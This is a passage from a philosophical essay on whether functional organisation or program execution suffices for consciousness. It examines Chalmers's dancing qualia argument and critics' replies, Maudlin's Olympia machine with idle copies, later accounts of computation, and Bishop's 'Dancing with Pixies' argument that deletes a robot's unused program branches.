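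Surgeons could in principle perform the experiment. Chalmers says he already knows that he would report a constant shade of red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But as with Schneider's Chip Test, he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed. The argument rests instead on the general principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in her experience.

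### Why the switch seemed harder to accept than fading

In 1995 Chalmers thought dancing qualia were an order of magnitude harder to accept than fading qualia. Joe, the half-silicon man with faded colours, is wrong about his experience, but it need not be changing dramatically, whereas the subject with the switch fails to notice a sudden and striking change. Chalmers also applied the argument to absent qualia. If absent qualia were possible, then somewhere between a conscious person and an unconscious robot there would be two similar systems, one with vivid experience and the other with tepid experience. Switching between them would make the subject's colours brighten and dull without his noticing.

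Mogensen points out that the subject of the dancing argument is conscious throughout, so the subject's failure to notice changes in his experience cannot be explained in the same way as a failure to notice gaps in consciousness. Mogensen also reports that Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and considered the fading argument stronger.

Chalmers adds that anyone who accepts dancing qualia should worry about her own experience. The molecules in a neuron keep changing while its function stays the same. We can expect evolution to have preserved that function, but there was no pressure to preserve the neuron's other properties. If experience depends on those properties, it may be changing all the time. People dismiss this idea because they think they would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia already believes that experience can change unnoticed.

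Someone who thinks experience requires neurons has a partial answer. Replacing molecules inside a living neuron leaves it a living neuron, so her theory does not predict that ordinary experience is unstable. Chalmers sees no principled reason why silicon should make a difference if changing the neuron's own materials does not. She could reply that silicon lacks whatever makes neurons necessary for experience. But until she can say what that is, she cannot be sure it stays the same in a healthy brain.

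Noa Latham used the same worry to argue for a stronger conclusion, that dancing qualia are logically impossible. He held that people can be certain their experience has not changed radically in the very recent past, and that they could not be certain of this if dancing qualia were logically possible. On a web page of replies to critics, which he stopped updating around 2005, Chalmers denies that anyone has this certainty. He thinks people can no more be certain of it than that the world did not come into existence a moment ago. He claims only that dancing qualia do not occur under the actual laws of nature.

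### What Chalmers leaves open

Two of the exceptions Chalmers concedes concern speed and history. If an isomorph runs much faster or slower than the original, surgeons cannot put its circuit into the original brain and expect normal behaviour. They could instead use a version of the isomorph that runs at the right speed, which leaves only the possibility that a change of speed alone inverts experience. A man born in the Southern Hemisphere might also see green where his physical twin born in the North sees red. Flipping a switch cannot rule this out because it does not change where anyone was born. Chalmers finds both possibilities arbitrary, and thinks the second would require the distant past to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain.

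The argument also does not rule out very mild inversions. Suppose that *u* is the largest unnoticeable difference between two colour experiences, and that such differences add up. Over ten stages, experience could then shift by up to 10*u* without a noticeable change at any stage. Chalmers's example is a dark red and a slightly darker red, with nine shades between them, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. Switching a larger part of the brain at each stage would lower the limit, to 5*u* for a fifth of the brain and 4*u* for a quarter.

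Surgeons cannot switch much more of the brain than that, because switching half of it might create a new person. We wouldn't expect the new person to notice a change, since he never had the old experience. But Chalmers thinks colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, surgeons could switch everything relevant to colour in one stage while leaving most of the brain alone, and the argument would rule out all inversions except those smaller than *u*.

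Finally, experience at the edge of the visual field might be inverted when the subject is not attending to it. Unattended colours would then depend on the material of the brain, and attended colours on its functional organization. An inverted green patch would presumably change back whenever the subject turned her attention to it. Chalmers considers this view coherent but theoretically very unsatisfying.

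### One subject or two

Two replies from 1998 extend the worry about identity to a small switch. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) discuss a switch that connects a man called Bob either to his own visual cortex or to a silicon copy. They call the whole system with the neural cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue. The experience changes when one system replaces the other, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change, and they accuse Chalmers of confusing the two. They think phrases like "inner eye" encourage the confusion by suggesting that the rest of the brain watches colours that the visual cortex sends to it.

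They also argue that neither system could experience a change. To notice one, SiliBob would have to remember the apple as red, and they think that remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. In SiliBob those mechanisms are silicon, so he would remember the apple as blue and believe it had always been blue.

Their second argument uses a switch that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. The silicon brain would be exactly the same if there had never been a carbon one, so SiliBob's experience cannot depend on what CarboBob saw a moment earlier. They think the same is true when the switch replaces only the cortex.

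Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"*, grants that organizational invariance might be true but denies that the thought experiments support it. According to Chalmers, Greenberg makes a similar objection to the switch, arguing that the system is realized twice, so there is no single inner eye to see the colours dance. Greenberg accepts that the subject would feel like the same person and would say so, but does not think this makes him the same person.

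Chalmers replies to both that he made the replacement small so that the subject would stay the same person. After a 75 percent replacement, someone might feel and report that he was the same person and be wrong. Replacing a small part of the visual cortex, which could be 5 percent of the brain or less, is unlikely to make anyone a different person. Chalmers also agrees that the subject does not experience a change, in the sense of noticing one. His argument requires only that one person has first one experience and then the other, and he finds it absurd that the person would not notice.

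This is a good reply to the charge of equivocation. The argument about memory explains why Bob would fail to notice, but if Bob is one person, the failure is still just as strange. The whole-brain switch is less useful to the critics than it looks, because a single person's survival is most doubtful in that case. Van Heuveln and colleagues would prefer not to count persons at all, since it seems equally reasonable to identify a person by material or by organization. But if new material in a small region were enough for a new subject, it is hard to see why the brain's ordinary turnover of matter would not also be enough.

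A variant avoids questions about memory and identity over time. The right half of the brain handles the left half of the visual field. Suppose surgeons switch only the colour circuits in the right half of the brain. If the material determines the colour, the apple should look blue on the left and red on the right to the same person at the same moment, yet he will judge that it is red all over. An opponent could deny that replacing half the circuits would change how half the apple looks, but she could not say that the two colours belong to different subjects at different times.

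### Whether a person would notice

The principle about noticing is more vulnerable. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, points to change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they see. In one case, after a brief interruption, someone fails to notice that he is talking to a different person. Chalmers notes that many such failures depend on inattention, but this one apparently does not, though it is hard to say exactly what the subject is attending to. Schwitzgebel also mentions that people disagree about ordinary experience. Some say they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual field along with sounds and the feeling of their shoes, while others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. He thinks at least one side must be radically wrong, even though both are normal and rational.

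These examples show that large errors about experience are possible, but none is quite like the switch. Pete, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, observes that people could have noticed what they miss in change blindness. The subject with the switch could not notice the change however hard he tried.

Schwitzgebel answers that the case is rigged. It resembles the sceptic's brain in a vat, which cannot detect that its surroundings are unreal because it receives the same signals a real world would send. The silicon copy also sends the usual signals, like the chip in the thirst example, so it is not absurd that the subject fails to notice the difference through introspection. In a later reply to John Hawthorne, Chalmers describes the functioning in the dancing scenario as highly unusual. He compares it to a mind that somebody has arranged to think sometimes that 5 + 7 = 12 and sometimes that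 5 + 7 = 14, without being able to tell the difference. This comparison fits Schwitzgebel's description of the case better than the original description, in which the subject's cognition is the same as usual.

The comparison with the vat assumes that a person is related to her experiences roughly as she is related to apples, so that an experience can change while all the signals it causes stay the same. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to find dancing qualia absurd, while someone who thinks an experience partly consists in what its subject can notice will side with Chalmers. The switch does not settle this disagreement, and someone who starts out undecided has to weigh how strange the result seems.

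Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, disputes the claim that the subject could not notice anything. If there is randomness in the brain, two matching circuits may drift into different states. Each might produce a normal series of outputs, but switching rapidly between them could produce a series that neither would produce alone. He compares this to a video made by alternating frames from two slightly different films, which could look wrong even if each film looked fine. Aides admits that people already see somewhat similar visual noise with their eyes closed, so the subject might not notice the effect.

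Surgeons could avoid the drift by matching the circuits' states at each flip, or by flipping the switch only once. Even without these precautions, the subject would notice a glitch in the signals, not that red had become blue, since signals of the same kind from a second neural circuit would produce the same glitch.

### A colour region replaced by a classical circuit

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, uses a replacement without a switch to argue that qualia affect what people do. He assumes that classical computer circuits are not conscious and imagines one replacing the brain region responsible for colour perception. The person can still tell a green object from a red one, because her brain processes the same information. But she no longer experiences green, so she must be relying on something like a gut feeling. Brownstein claims that people know whether a decision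 rests on conscious awareness or a gut feeling. The person would therefore behave differently, although the circuit was supposed to preserve how her brain functions. He attributes the contradiction to epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effect on the physical world.

His argument combines three claims:

1. The circuit preserves everything the colour region does for the rest of the brain.
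2. The person loses her experience of colour.
3. If she lost it, she would know, and her behaviour would show it.

These claims cannot all be true. The third closely resembles Chalmers's principle about noticing but explicitly adds behaviour, and Brownstein supports it by appealing to what consciousness is ordinarily like. Chalmers would keep the first claim and reject the second. Brownstein assumes the second, so he should reject the first. If the experience of green helps to cause what a person says, and the circuit produces no such experience, then the circuit will not send the right signals unless something else makes up for the loss. A circuit that fails to send the right signals is not a working substitute, so the example would not bear on organizational invariance.

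So the argument adds no independent reason to think that a working substitute would remove colour experience. It repeats the disputed assumption that silicon cannot be conscious. Brownstein acknowledges that the verdict on epiphenomenalism here would depend on whether classical circuits are conscious, or can at least join with neurons in producing experience.

### The circuit that affects nothing

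All of this assumes that the unused circuit can be ignored. Chalmers says that the silicon circuit is irrelevant to his processing before the flip. After the flip, the neural circuit is left "dangling", and he considers it irrelevant to functional organization because it affects no other component and does not direct behaviour. Van Heuveln and colleagues agree that the cortex that is off has no effect on the connected system's experience.

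This does not follow from Chalmers's definition of functional organization, which covers how every component depends on the others. If a dangling circuit still receives signals, the states of its components depend on the rest of the brain. If those components count as part of the system, installing the backup changes the organization, and the principle of organizational invariance does not settle whether experience changes too. Chalmers has to draw the system's boundary to exclude parts that have no effect on the rest.

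The boundary matters to some of his opponents, such as those who accept a local theory, on which the right activity in visual neurons is enough for visual experience. After the flip, the silicon circuit keeps the rest of the brain working normally, so the dangling neurons receive the same signals and fire exactly as before. On the local theory, they may still be producing an experience of red, even though it can no longer affect what the subject says. If silicon activity of the right kind also produces blue, then red and blue are both present before and after the flip, so the flip doesn't change which experiences are present.

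To exclude this, Chalmers needs the further premise that a part contributes to a person's experience only if it affects the rest of her. Many people would accept this premise. If a dish of neurons in another room received copies of all the signals that reach someone's visual cortex, it would be odd to say that the dish added to what she saw. But the premise is about causal connections and does not follow from the claim that material makes no difference.

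Chalmers can also avoid relying on it. He mentions that the backup could be completely isolated until the flip, and that the neural circuit could be destroyed at the flip. He says such changes affect only a few details, but they matter against the local theorist because together they ensure that no silicon copy is running before the flip and no visual neurons are firing after it. Surgeons would have to put the silicon circuit into the right state at the moment of the flip and would need a fresh circuit for each further flip. The subject would still go from red to blue without noticing.

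There remains the fact that the backup would have acted if somebody had set the switch differently. The network of three units described earlier, in which B copies A one step late and C comes on if A or B was on, shows what kind of difference this is. Add a unit D that also starts at 0 and copies A one step late, and a switch that connects either B or D to C:

C(t+1) = A(t) OR B(t), with the switch at B

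C(t+1) = A(t) OR D(t), with the switch at D

B and D are always in the same state, so C does the same thing at either switch setting, whatever the inputs. If somebody removes D and leaves the switch at B, C still does the same thing for every input. The removal changes only what C would do if the switch were at D's empty position. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and the switch at B, C goes 0, 1, 1, 1. With the switch at the empty position throughout, it would have gone 0, 1, 1, 0, because at time 3 A is off and C needs the signal from B or its copy.

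So the backup affects what would have happened if the wiring had been different, but not how the system would have responded to other inputs. It is therefore irrelevant on the dispositional view as defined here. Someone could extend the view to include changes in wiring. But every brain would have behaved differently under countless rewirings, including ones that connect it to objects on a nearby shelf, and it is hard to believe that experience depends on all of those.

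The answer changes if the input can operate the switch. Suppose the circuit in use responds correctly to apples but not to lemons, and a lemon would trip the switch and bring in the backup. While the woman looks at an apple, the backup still affects nothing. But she would now have responded correctly to a lemon partly because of the backup, and removing it would reduce the system's counterfactual sensitivity without changing anything that actually happens. Chalmers's comparison with a swallowed circuit no longer works, because a swallowed circuit would not have helped her recognize the lemon.

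## Maudlin's machine with idle parts

The backup for recognizing lemons does nothing while the woman looks at an apple, but it changes what her brain would do if she saw a lemon. Maudlin argues against computational theories of consciousness with a machine made almost entirely of such backups. He calls it Olympia, after the automaton in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann.

Maudlin argues against the claim that running the right program is enough for experience, which he states in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine has a list of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step it reads a cell, changes the entry if necessary, moves to another cell and goes into its next state. A table specifies what the machine would do for every combination of state and entry. If a computational theory of consciousness is true, there is some program, tape and sequence of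 steps such that any machine that goes through those steps under that program has, for example, a toothache.

Maudlin asks how little physical activity it takes to run a program. His argument does not rely on the machine being made of something strange. Like Chalmers, he thinks it is just as hard to understand how neurons could produce experience. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, a machine that lies in pieces for 999 years out of every 1,000 and is assembled only long enough to perform one step.

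### A run reduced to one moving arm

Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for a 1 and an empty one for a 0.

The troughs can stand in any order, as long as Klara has a map of them. Two troughs can be joined by a pipe so that they fill and empty together, which makes them count as one cell. Maudlin can therefore arrange the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache run, adding a second, connected trough wherever Klara returns to an earlier cell. Klara then works steadily from left to right.

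A much simpler device can make the same changes to the water. An arm with a hose travels along the row of troughs. Maudlin calls this arm the armature. Rods and barriers, set up in advance, determine whether it fills each trough, empties it or leaves it alone. If each position of the arm counts as the machine state that Klara would be in at that step, the arm also goes through the right states in the right order. But it would do the same whatever was in the troughs. At most, it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. Maudlin thinks that saying this was enough for a toothache would make a mockery of the computational theory.

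A program that adds one to a binary number shows what the arm lacks, though it is far too simple to be a candidate for experience. The lowest digit is on the left, and the machine starts there in a state called "carry". If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves right, still carrying. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stops. Given troughs that hold 1, 1, 0, which stand for three, it leaves 0, 0, 1, or four. An arm that empties the first two troughs and fills the third produces the same result. If the troughs had held 1, 0, 0, or one, the machine would have left 0, 1, 0, but the arm would still have left 0, 0, 1.

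### The copies that never move

Maudlin restores the missing responses with a float in each trough and many copies of Klara. A latch holds each float at the water level expected at that point in the run, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. The float then rises or falls only if the water is at a different level. If it moves, it pulls a chain that removes a block of wood from the gears of one of the copies. The block had kept that copy frozen in the state Klara would be in at that step. The copy takes over from there, and another chain stops the arm.

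For a run with steps numbered 0 to N, Maudlin needs N + 2 copies, one for each step and one to continue the program if the arm reaches the end. The whole assembly is called Olympia. By definition, Olympia is in a given machine state if a running copy is in that state or if the arm is over a trough that corresponds to that state.

In the adding example, N is 2, so there are four copies of the adding machine:

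| Troughs at the start | The adding machine leaves | The arm alone leaves | The arm with copies leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (actual) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

If the troughs held 1, 0, 0, the first float would stay up and the second would drop. The copy frozen over the second trough would then start in the carry state, read 0, write 1 and stop. In the actual run, no float moves, no chain tightens and the copies do nothing.

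### Five claims that cannot all be true

Suppose Olympia goes through the toothache run. Maudlin's argument can be set out as a conflict between five claims:

1. Experience during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period.
2. Attaching or detaching the idle copies makes no difference to that activity.
3. A machine runs a program just when it goes through the right states and would also have responded correctly to other inputs.
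4. Running the right program is enough for experience.
5. A system that performs only a trivial computation has no experience.

Olympia runs the toothache program, and so has a toothache, only when the copies are attached. Without them, only the arm's trivial computation remains. But the physical activity is the same either way, so if experience depends only on physical activity, Olympia has a toothache in both cases or in neither.

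Without the claim about trivial computations, which is easy to overlook, the other four imply only that an arm with a hose has a toothache all by itself. Someone could accept this, but Maudlin thinks doing so would mean giving up computationalism's central idea, that mental states come from complex computational structure. He rejects the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but allows that it may be necessary.

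A computationalist might instead say that attaching the copies changes the activity, because it changes which counterfactuals are true. Maudlin answers with a pinball game. Removing pins that the ball never comes near doesn't change the ball's path or how physicists would explain it, although it might change what would happen if the ball were pushed differently.

He also describes two changes much smaller than removing the copies. In one, somebody hangs a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, without touching them. The copies would now jam if they started, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the other, the chains rust a little more with each run until they would break if a float pulled them. According to the computational theory, the toothache stops at that point, even though the run itself is no different.

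Maudlin then applies the argument to the brain. Suppose researchers record every neuron during two periods and find identical firing. Between the two periods, somebody has cut a connection that played no part in either. Maudlin says a computationalist would have to admit that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second. This example is less convincing than Olympia, because cutting one unused connection changes very little of what the brain would do in other circumstances, and a computationalist could say the remaining organization is enough for the same experience. Jamming every copy of Klara, by contrast, removes nearly all of Olympia's ability to respond to other tapes.

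Bruno Marchal independently found a related argument in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a summary of Maudlin's paper written for a mailing list. In Marchal's movie-graph argument, a film of a machine's earlier activity is projected onto the machine to supply the signals that its broken components no longer produce. Maudlin's copies instead supply missing counterfactuals. Unlike Maudlin, Marchal keeps the computational theory and gives up the claim that experience depends on physical activity.

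### Whether Olympia runs the program

Some critics deny that Olympia runs the toothache program. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system computes only if the input is an active cause of its computational activity. The water levels in Olympia's troughs don't cause the arm to do anything, so Olympia does not meet this condition. Barnes therefore rejects the idea, part of the third claim, that going through the right states and having the right counterfactuals is enough to run a program.

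It may be possible to rebuild Olympia to meet this condition. The arm could stop at every trough, with a catch that releases it only if the water is at the expected level. In the adding example, the weight of the water releases the catch at the first two troughs, and a spring releases it at the third because that trough is empty. The water levels then help cause the arm's movements, but the copies remain idle. Barnes could reply that the input should determine which operation the machine performs, whereas here it only lets the arm continue. But part of what it means for the input to determine the operation is that a different input would have led to a different operation, and Olympia's idle copies ensure that it would.

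In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Gray Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. An algorithm covers every possible tape, but only one run takes place. If experience depends on the actual computation, the copies might be irrelevant to it. A computationalist who says this still has to explain what makes a single run a computation. An explanation that ignores what the machine would do with other inputs may imply that Putnam's rock computes too.

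Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, thinks the conflict arises because consciousness depends on activity, while computation is supposed to depend on structure. He keeps experience tied to activity and changes the account of computation. On his theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, and requires no extraneous structure. He calls this theory dispositional, but it is about computation and differs from the dispositional view of experience.

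A thing can keep a disposition even when the matching counterfactual is false. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if somebody dropped it. Similarly, a strip of metal near a gear does not change the gear itself, so the gear is still disposed to turn even though it would now jam. If a computation depends on dispositions of this kind, Maudlin's strips do not affect it. If the copies are extraneous too, the arm performs the same trivial computation with or without them, and Olympia never has a toothache.

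Deciding which structure is extraneous is harder. Klara presumably also has gears that stay still during the toothache run. Without them, Klara might be running a different program that happens to match the toothache program on this tape. A theory that excludes Olympia's copies but includes Klara's unused gears has to explain the difference, since neither moves. If it excludes the gears too, it needs another way to determine which program Klara is running.

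Klein notes in a later handbook chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, that Maudlin takes computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. He adds that the argument does not need Putnam's claim that almost anything runs every program, because Maudlin assumes that the right counterfactual requirements prevent this. A computationalist could add further requirements, such as Chalmers's, that a machine's state have parts, each in its own region. Olympia would probably fail this requirement, because while its arm is moving, the arm's position alone fixes the whole machine state. But an engineer could give each part its own recording and its own idle backup. Every region would then go through the right states and would have responded correctly to other inputs, with most of the machinery still idle.

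### Whether idle parts can matter to experience

The remaining option is to deny that experience depends only on activity. Campero and colleagues point out that integrated information theory does this, because it includes inactive elements in the causal structure that determines consciousness. However, the theory does not help a computationalist, because it allows two systems that compute the same function to differ in consciousness.

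Maudlin asks how the rest of Olympia could "know" that the strips of metal are there. This is a good question if the strips are supposed to causally affect the toothache. But someone who holds the dispositional view can reply that the strips matter because they affect what the machine could do. A bridge's capacity to carry a lorry can likewise depend on girders that currently bear very little load, without those girders having to send a signal to the rest of the bridge. If having an experience partly consists in having a capacity, idle parts can contribute to it in the same way.

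Maudlin accepts that intelligence seems more like a capacity than a toothache does. He thinks a toothache exists entirely in the event of feeling it, which would make it more like a bridge's collapse than its strength. But he is reluctant to let idle parts matter even to intelligence. If they did, adding the strips of metal could make Olympia solve a problem stupidly instead of intelligently, even though its movements would be exactly the same.

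The comparison with a bridge shows that dependence on idle parts is not always absurd, but it does not explain why a toothache, which seems to be an event, should depend on a capacity. Campero and colleagues cite Fekete and Edelman, who think that anyone who says experience depends on potential activity needs to explain how.

Maudlin adds that computationalists rely on intuitions like his when they argue that silicon could replace neurons. They ask how it could matter whether neurons or chips carry the impulses, if the pattern is the same. He thinks people who believe a strip of metal touching nothing could end a toothache are in no position to ask this. Chalmers's version of gradual replacement is less vulnerable to this objection, because he also argues that Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience.

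Anaesthesia might seem to provide evidence about idle parts. Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, such as neurons that would have fired, and not just neurons that would have stayed silent. This is what the activity view predicts. If the dispositions of silent neurons mattered enough, a drug that disabled only those neurons could remove consciousness without changing any activity.

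The evidence is consistent with both views. A drug that stops neurons from firing changes both what the brain does and what it would do in response to other inputs, so the dispositional view also predicts that consciousness could be lost. A drug that disabled only the silent neurons would in principle distinguish the views, but as with Schneider's Chip Test, the person's reports would be the same whether or not her experience had changed.

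### Counterfactuals that active parts carry

At the end of his paper, Maudlin suggests that theories that make computation necessary for a mind should require physical activity in the system to directly support the counterfactuals that make up the program. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma develop a similar idea. They require the component that carries each counterfactual to be active in producing the system's current state. They intend this condition to exclude both replayed runs, which have too few counterfactuals, and machines like Olympia, whose counterfactuals depend on inactive parts.

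They think this follows from their definition of an intrinsic partition, a way of grouping a system's physical states into computational states that belong to the system itself. The grouping has to meet five requirements:

1. Physical causal processes within the system support the transitions between groups.
2. Admissible interventions, such as stimulating a part or holding it fixed, change those transitions and the readings from the system's parts in systematic, lawful ways.
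3. The resulting structure stays the same if somebody relabels the variables in a way that preserves it.
4. The groups differ in their causal roles and not just in how an observer interprets them.
5. The current group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group.

Their example has two registers, x and y, and an input, u:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is x. If both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, then x goes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A recording could produce the same output. But if somebody had set y to 0 at time 1, x would have stayed at 0, while the recording would have continued unchanged. The recording fails the condition because it has no part that plays the role of y. The original system meets it because it reads and writes y at every step.

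Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm moves and the copies are idle, so their reply works only if it applies to the copies. The counterfactuals then do not count while the copies are attached, because they depend on inactive parts, and they are gone once the copies are detached. Olympia therefore lacks Klara's organization in both cases, and the toothache no longer depends on whether the copies are attached. Like Barnes, Kanai and Ma deny that the right states and counterfactuals are enough for the kind of computation that matters.

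The five requirements alone do not produce this result. The attached copies meet the requirements about interventions and relabelling, although Kanai and Ma say that an idle component fails them. In the adding example, if somebody drains the second trough before the arm arrives, the float drops and an attached copy writes 1 and stops, as the program requires. The intervention has a systematic effect, and an empty trough in the carry state always leads to stopping.

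With the copies detached, the arm moves from the drained second trough to the third, so by the original labelling it is still in the carry state. The third trough is also empty, but this time the arm goes from carry to stop. The same state and input have led to different next states, which breaks the fifth requirement. The definition therefore distinguishes Olympia with the copies attached from Olympia with the copies detached, a distinction that Maudlin thinks cannot matter to experience. Kanai and Ma also need the condition about activity to exclude the attached copies.

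They also need to say when a part is active. The register y counts as active even when it holds 0, because the system still reads it. Campero and colleagues similarly suggest that an artificial neuron can carry information by not firing. If a part is active whenever something checks it, Olympia's floats may count, because the arm releases every latch. Kanai and Ma also say that removing an idle part leaves the present dynamics unchanged. If that is enough to make a part idle, many silent neurons might not count as active, even though their silence could help the brain represent what a person sees.

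A more serious problem affects even parts that are clearly active. In the run above, y is 0 at time 2, but it would have been 1 if the input at time 1 had been 1. Suppose somebody adds a metal strip that would stop y from changing to 1 at time 2. The strip touches nothing in the actual run, and the system reads and writes y exactly as before. But the system would now respond differently to another input, so on Kanai and Ma's account its organization has changed. If experience depends on that organization, experience might change too, although the activity is the same. Kanai and Ma could borrow Klein's answer and say that the strip leaves the register's own disposition intact. But rust inside the register could remove the disposition itself, again without changing anything in the run.

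## Bishop's robot with its unused program branches deleted

Bishop argues against functionalism, which in this debate is the view that a system has its experiences because of the program it runs. He imagines a robot that loses its unused dispositions one by one until it can do only one thing. Rust inside a register, for example, could remove one of the register's dispositions without changing the run. Bishop argues that the robot's experience, if it has any, stays the same throughout, and that counterfactuals therefore make no difference to experience. He adapts the method from Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons, but deletes pieces of a program instead.

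### A wheel with its brake settings known in advance

Turing's wheel, with its three positions and its brake, also has a lamp, which lights when the wheel is at q3. A small table describes the whole machine:

| | At q1 | At q2 | At q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, brake off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, brake on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

If nobody has decided what the brake will do, the wheel's possible paths branch at each tick. Starting at q1, it could be in any of the three positions two ticks later. Specifying the brake setting for every tick leaves only one path. For example, if the wheel starts at q1 and the brake is off, off, on and off, it goes q1, q2, q3, q3, q1.

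Digital computers also move between definite states, so a program with a specified input goes through a single sequence of states over any finite period. A machine with no inputs could go through the same sequence, and Putnam's mapping can match any such sequence to the successive states of a rock.

However, specifying the input simplifies only the description of the wheel, which still has a working brake. Chalmers's objection to Putnam therefore still applies, and Bishop needs a separate argument that the unused possibilities don't affect experience.

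### Deleting the paths the robot does not take

His argument goes as follows:

1. Robot R1 runs a program that reproduces the organization of a conscious system in as much detail as Chalmers requires. Suppose that R1 is therefore conscious.
2. For a limited period, R1's camera faces a red square, and R1 repeatedly reports the colour.
3. At one point where the program could have gone either way, an engineer deletes the path that R1 does not take. R1 still gives the same reports.
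4. The engineer does this at every such point. The last robot, R2, has no branches left and can do only one run.
5. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the experience of bright red must change somewhere between R1 and R2.
6. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a sequence of states that neither of them enters. It is implausible that experience depends on the mere presence of such a sequence.
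7. So R2 has the same experience as R1.

If this argument works, a system can lose its counterfactual sensitivity and keep its experience. To extend it to rocks, Bishop borrows two ideas. The first, from Turing, is that hardware makes no difference to a computation, so a processor built from toilet rolls would go through the same computational states as one made by Intel. The second, from Putnam, is a mapping that labels the states of any open physical system (one that outside influences can reach) with the states of R1's run. Bishop concludes that if R1 feels anything, so does every open physical system.

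Bishop's claim is weaker than Putnam's claim that every open system implements every automaton, since it needs only a match with one run over a limited time. He still thinks it is enough to refute functionalism, because hardly anyone believes that rocks experience red. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Bishop calls the argument "Dancing with Pixies" and says that the implausibility of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, means we must reject any computational account of experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) endorses the argument and adds clouds, rivers and the economy to the list of things that would be conscious if functionalism were true.

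Bishop describes R2 in two ways. He introduces it as a robot whose states come from an open physical system by way of Putnam's mapping, and then says that deleting R1's unused branches turns R1 into a copy of R2. But deleting branches leaves a computer with a shorter program, whereas the first description would fit even a rock whose states were labelled using the mapping. From here on, R2 means the computer.

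### A jammed camera and a blind person

Chalmers objected in discussion that R1 is sensitive to its input, while R2 acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a case in which the link breaks between R1's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the current camera image, so that the frame store always holds a picture of a red square. R1 will then report a red square whatever is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and it reads the same numbers as before. Bishop concludes that R1's experience must also be unchanged, although it will be more like a hallucination if the square is gone. So insensitivity to input cannot be what deprives R2 of experience.

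In the replies to critics on his web page, Chalmers grants that a robot with a jammed camera could be conscious, because its cognitive processes can remain counterfactually sensitive when its input is fixed, and he says this sensitivity is what matters. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid system programmed to go through one specific series of brain states. A blind person lacks one kind of input, but her thoughts still depend on one another in the usual way. Chalmers finds it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the preprogrammed system is not.

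Jamming the input and deleting the unused branches both stop a network from responding to the outside world, but in the jammed network the parts still respond to each other. In the network of three units, A copies the input, B copies A, and C comes on if A or B was on one step earlier. If the input is jammed at 1, C comes on at time 2 and stays on. If somebody switched A and B off at time 2, C would go off at time 3, because it still follows its rule. After the deletions, each unit only plays back its states from this run, so switching off A and B at time 2 would make no difference to C.

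So the frame store does not show that R2 is conscious. Bishop has removed one kind of sensitivity, and R2 has lost another.

Chalmers also denies that the fading qualia argument applies to Bishop's series. The argument depended on Joe, whose brain is half silicon, being as rational as Dave. Chalmers thinks the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's cognitive states, including its beliefs. A robot halfway along the series still says "red", but it has lost much of its ability to answer other questions, notice changes or draw conclusions from them. If its experience fades too, it has fewer and fewer beliefs to be wrong about, so it is not a rational being who is badly wrong about what it sees. Chalmers adds that it is not obvious how the deletions would work in a system whose state has many interacting parts, but he does not press the objection.

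This seems right but incomplete. Believing the square is red plausibly involves being ready to say something else if it turns green, so deleting that readiness could damage the belief without affecting what the robot actually does. But the reply works only if beliefs disappear at least as early as experience does. If the experience of red weakened after the first few deletions, while the robot could still reason about almost everything, the robot would be in much the same position as Joe. Chalmers does not explain why beliefs should disappear that early.

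Bishop can also argue without appealing to mistaken beliefs. Step 6 is the direct claim that sequences the robot never enters cannot matter, and it does not depend on Joe's predicament. In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, Bishop (2009) says that this first reply to Chalmers followed from Maudlin's principle that the same physical activity brings the same experience. To someone who accepts that principle, it does not matter whether R2 has beliefs.

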